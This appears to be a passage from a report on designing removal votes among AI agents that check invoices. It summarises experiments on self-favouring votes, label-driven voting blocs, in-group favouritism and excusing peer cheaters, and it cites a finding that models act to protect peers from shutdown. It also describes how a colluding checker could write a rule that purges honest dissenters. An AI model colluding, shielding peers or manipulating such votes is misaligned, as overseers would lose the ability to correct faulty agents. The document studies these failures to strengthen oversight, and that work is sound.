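The calculations for nine voters assumed that each one weighs the evidence and is sometimes wrong. In experiments, language models' votes also depended on when a removal would take effect, whether the voter itself would be removed, and which labels the agents could see. None of these factors is relevant to whether the accused agent has drifted.

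### Voting in a shared fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a lake and make its laws. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends the fishing game in which Barbi and colleagues tested their monitor. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's capacity. An agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and one that falls short and has no savings leaves the game permanently.

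After fishing, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent. The software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, such as the removal of an agent called Kate. A law that wins a majority then runs again in every later round.

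In one version of the game, the lake easily feeds all five agents. In another, it can barely feed them if they save in the early rounds. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. Unless the group has saved enough, it must then remove an agent or let one starve. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, made 2,171 proposals across the three versions.

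| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agent named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal deferred until some later condition, with nobody named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Agents often proposed removing someone but hardly ever agreed to it, and only 6 of 366 proposed laws that named a victim passed. In the harshest version, 1 of 40 runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the models could reason at length before acting, they passed more removals and 11 of 40 runs succeeded, all with a smaller group.

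These laws failed partly because even the agents they would have spared rarely voted for them. Most of the named removal laws in the harshest version would have removed two or more of the five agents at once. Agents that such a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and agents that it would spare voted for it 18% of the time. Few of the failed laws would therefore have passed even if the agents they would remove had been barred from voting.

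### Removal now or later

Deferred laws may have passed more often because they differed in other ways, so Rehm ran a controlled test. It used a law, taken from one of the games, that limits catches when fish run low and removes any agent that can't catch enough to live on. Rehm changed one number in the law to create two versions. In one, the removal happened at once and the ballot named the victim. In the other, it happened only if the stock later fell to 10, and the ballot listed no effects. Voters approved the immediate version on 8.3% of ballots and the deferred version on 54.7%.

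For comparison, Rehm also rewrote the law so that it helped the struggling agent instead of removing it. Approval was 60.1% for the immediate version and 63.0% for the deferred one. Approval for removal was about 52 points lower than for help in the immediate version, but only 8 points lower in the deferred one.

Most voters who saw the deferred ballot noticed that the law would remove agents. The summary stated this, and two thirds of them mentioned the removal in their reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, approval fell for both versions, but voters were still about eight times as likely to approve the deferred removal as the other version.

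The immediate and deferred ballots differed in both timing and naming, so a follow-up varied each factor separately. The table gives the share of ballots that approved the removal.

| When the removal happens | Victim on the ballot | A peer would go | The voter would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Unnamed | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Now | Named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Later | Unnamed | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Later | Named | 50.6% | 15.3% |

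When the agent to be removed was a peer, approval differed by 36 to 40 percentage points between immediate and deferred removal, while naming the peer made little difference on average. Both effects varied widely between models. Naming the peer in a deferred removal lowered approval by 33 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised it by 33 with Mistral Small 4. In the original test, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved none of its 60 immediate removals and all 60 deferred ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly everything. Changing the voters' model could therefore lead to quite different verdicts on the same record.

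A motion to remove checker 7 today resembles the ballots that voters rejected most often. Voters might more readily accept a standing rule, adopted before any checker is under suspicion, that removes any checker after it makes three approvals without a purchase order. But their readiness to accept such rules is dangerous if a colluding checker writes one. It could propose removing any checker that disagrees with the majority ten times, which would eventually remove checker 3 for being right about the exempt supplier. Before a vote on a standing rule, the office could run it on old records and list the checkers it would have removed.

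### Self-interest and due process

In 98% of removal laws, the program named no agent, so the agent that proposed the law learned from the preview whom it would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85% of the time when the preview named a peer and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models favoured themselves in this way.

Rehm also tested how much a short note at the top of the ballot could change the vote, using various notes with a law that simply removed one agent. Each figure below comes from 240 ballots spread over the three levels of scarcity. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the law was different and about half the ballots came from models that reasoned at length before voting.

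| Note on the ballot | Approved removing a peer | Approved own removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| Removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Agents have a duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Agents should put their own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

When the ballot carried no note, agents voted half the time to remove a peer that had done nothing wrong. A note requiring due process cut this by about 28 percentage points, nearly three times as much as a note warning that the peer would not survive.

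However, the law met none of the three conditions. Every voter that applied the note should have rejected the law, but 22.5% of ballots approved it. The accounts office shouldn't rely on voters to apply such a rule. Its software could block a vote on checker 7 until the file contains the invoice number, the failed database search and the date of a warning.

The note also seems to need voters that reason before they answer. In the harshest version, it lowered approval from 53 to 18 of 70 ballots when models reasoned at length, but only from 34 to 30 of 70 when they answered directly. These counts combine votes on peers with votes on the voter itself, and the effect varied widely between models.

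Rehm never tested a removal that satisfied the conditions. The note may have made voters check the evidence, or it may just have made them reluctant to remove anyone. If reluctance explains the result, the same note would also protect a checker that really had drifted.

Notes about duty and self-interest mainly changed how agents voted on whether to remove themselves. In the harshest version, agents accepted their own removal on 91% of ballots with the duty note and 2.5% with the self-interest note. The duty note also included praise for hard choices and a promised reward for sacrifice, so the 91% overstates the effect of appealing to duty alone. Still, whoever writes the ballot can change the result, which is a reason to settle its wording before anyone makes an accusation. Asking voters whether they see an ethical problem would not help much, because they reported one on more than 90% of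 ballots with every note, whichever way they voted.

### Labels that split the voters

Voters may also form blocs. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, September 2026) studied this in a game called Exclusion. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents ran on three to five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In every round, each agent had to name one other agent to remove and send a message to two agents. An agent left the game when about two thirds of the group named it. The group won if it shrank to its target size within 20 rounds, or 30 for the largest groups. The target was between two and five agents, depending on the group's make-up.

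The researchers changed only what the agents could see about one another. Some groups saw no model names, some saw the true ones, and some saw false ones. To find voting blocs, they recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote of a colleague that had just written to it. A program then grouped agents that tended to follow one another, and a score measured how well these clusters matched the names shown. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. Where names were hidden, they compared the clusters with the agents' true model families.

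| Agents | Labels | Match between blocs and labels | Groups that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hidden | 0.04–0.07 | 100% |
| | True | 0.65–0.76 | 88.7% |
| | False | 0.67–0.69 | 95.0% |
| 12 | Hidden | 0.05–0.08 | 82.5% |
| | True | 0.59–0.62 | 50.0% |
| | False | 0.58 | 57.5% |
| 25 | Hidden | 0.02–0.04 | 8% |
| | True | 0.55–0.61 | 0% |
| | False | 0.55–0.59 | 0% |

The blocs followed the labels even when the labels were false, so real similarities between the models can't explain the blocs. Arbitrary colour labels also produced blocs, with scores of up to 0.95. The paper's headline figure, a fall in success from 96% to 81%, is an average of this game and another in which agents elect a leader.

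Hiding the labels works partly because models are poor at recognising themselves. They named their own model family correctly in 35% of answers when they saw no label, and repeated the false label in 78% of answers when they were given one.

In Exclusion, agents had no good reason to name one colleague instead of another, so a shared label may have been a convenient way to coordinate. Evidence about the accused might weaken the label's effect, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave groups difficult science questions with known answers, true labels again produced blocs, though weaker ones, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40. Groups of nine submitted the correct answer 75.0% of the time with true labels and 81.8% without labels. All the models tested were fairly small, and none were closed.

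In a removal vote, blocs would do the same kind of harm as clones. Suppose removal takes five of nine votes, and the voters form three blocs of three that each vote as one. With the error rates assumed earlier, a blameless checker's chance of removal rises from 0.09% to 2.8%, and a drifted checker's falls from 90% to 78%.

### Favouring a group because others do

A larger study suggests that labels matter less when favouritism has a downside. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models this way and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

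When agents could not keep any points for themselves, they typically gave the insider about 6 points more than the outsider on the basis of a group name alone. When they could keep points, the gap was only about 2. In that case, what agents had seen during the ten rounds mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the invented history showed agents always sharing equally, and agents favoured the outsiders when it showed their own group doing so. The agents therefore seem to copy what they have seen others do. GPT-6 Astra almost always split the points evenly in live games, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading an invented history of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 barely copied such favouritism, with a gap of 0.8 points, so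 the effect isn't universal among recent models.

The voters in the accounts office might likewise learn to protect their colleagues by watching others do it. Chen found two signs of this. Several models, mostly older ones, gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheater from the other group. Agents could give up a point to disown a cheater publicly, and the share of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 agents that did so dropped by 56 to 81 percentage points when the rest of the group excused the cheating. This is another reason for checkers to vote before they hear one another's opinions.

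An agent's past behaviour can matter more than its group. When a member of the model's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. A capable model that sees what checker 7 did may therefore give less weight to checker 7's group. But sharing points is very different from removing a colleague, and some results changed with the wording, particularly on smaller models.

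*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026) reports that models may act to protect a peer from shutdown, so voters may shield an agent even without a group label.

### Accuracy is still unmeasured

None of these experiments measured how well agents judge drift. In the fishery, agents removed one another because food was short, and the removed agent had usually broken no rule. In Exclusion, nobody was guilty and agents had to vote for another agent, so every vote accused someone at random or for a bad reason. Chen's agents reacted to cheats, but they knew for certain who had cheated. These experiments therefore don't support the assumption that a voter votes against 10% of blameless agents and 70% of drifted ones, or any other estimate of those rates.

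A better test would give voters the record of a failure whose cause the testers already know, as *POIROT* (2026) does. After a group of agents fails at a task, each agent votes on which parts of the system caused the failure. *POIROT* counts the votes that name exactly the parts at fault, and the votes that name all of those parts, with or without others. The difference between the two counts is the number of votes that found every part at fault but also blamed one that was not. The paper also counts votes that blame no part, which Exclusion did not allow.

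The accounts office could do the same with seeded drift by mixing the altered checker's records with those of sound checkers and asking the nine voters which checker is at fault. Some files should contain no fault.

### A ballot for the accounts office

The experiments support some rules for a removal ballot, though mostly from other kinds of decision.

| Rule | What researchers tested | What is inferred |
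|---|---|---|
| Hide model names from voters | Hiding them eliminated blocs and raised success in Exclusion | Verdicts on drift will be more accurate |
| Bar the accused from voting | Agents rarely approved their own removal | Barring them improves the result; nobody compared the two |
| Require stated evidence | A due-process note cut approval of an unsupported removal by 28 points | Voters will still remove an agent when the evidence is good |
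| Fix the wording and let voters reason first | Notes changed votes, and due process worked better with reasoning | The same holds for a vote about drift |
| Leave the final act to a person or a separate authority | A separate program expelled imposters accurately in a chess experiment | A person, or a program judging invoices, will do as well |

The rule about labels should cover any tag that several voters share. Colours were enough to create blocs, so team names and specialities might be too. The vote-counting software still needs a record of which model each voter runs on so it can cap clone groups.

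The office could also give the accused agent a temporary name. In Chen's experiment, when group labels were hidden, giving the two candidates new names removed nearly all favouritism in 14 of 15 models, because agents could no longer tell who belonged to their group. Nobody has tried this in a removal vote, and a detailed record might still reveal who the accused is.

A ballot on checker 7 could then list four invoices that "the accused" approved, the database result for each, the date of the warning and the exact rule. Voters would choose between removal, no removal and not enough evidence. The last option is also an inference, but it avoids forcing a voter to make an accusation without grounds.

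The evidence for a separate authority comes from *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026). In its experiment, a small team of agents, including one imposter, chose chess moves together. An overseer outside the team estimated the probability that each agent was the imposter and expelled any agent above 50%. It expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven team decisions on average. It expelled only one honest agent in the whole test, after the imposter had gone.

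This separate authority should not be the agent that brings the accusation. When Rehm let one agent in the fishery pass laws without a vote, all 32 removal laws took effect.

The office also shouldn't let a program like the chess overseer remove checkers by itself. The overseer raised about one false flag per 796 harmless turns, which is rare enough for a game of 20 turns. But if each of the office's 200 daily messages counted as a turn, the overseer would remove a checker that was working properly about every four days. A person could catch some of those mistakes by reading the file before each removal, and the checker can stay in quarantine until the file has been read.
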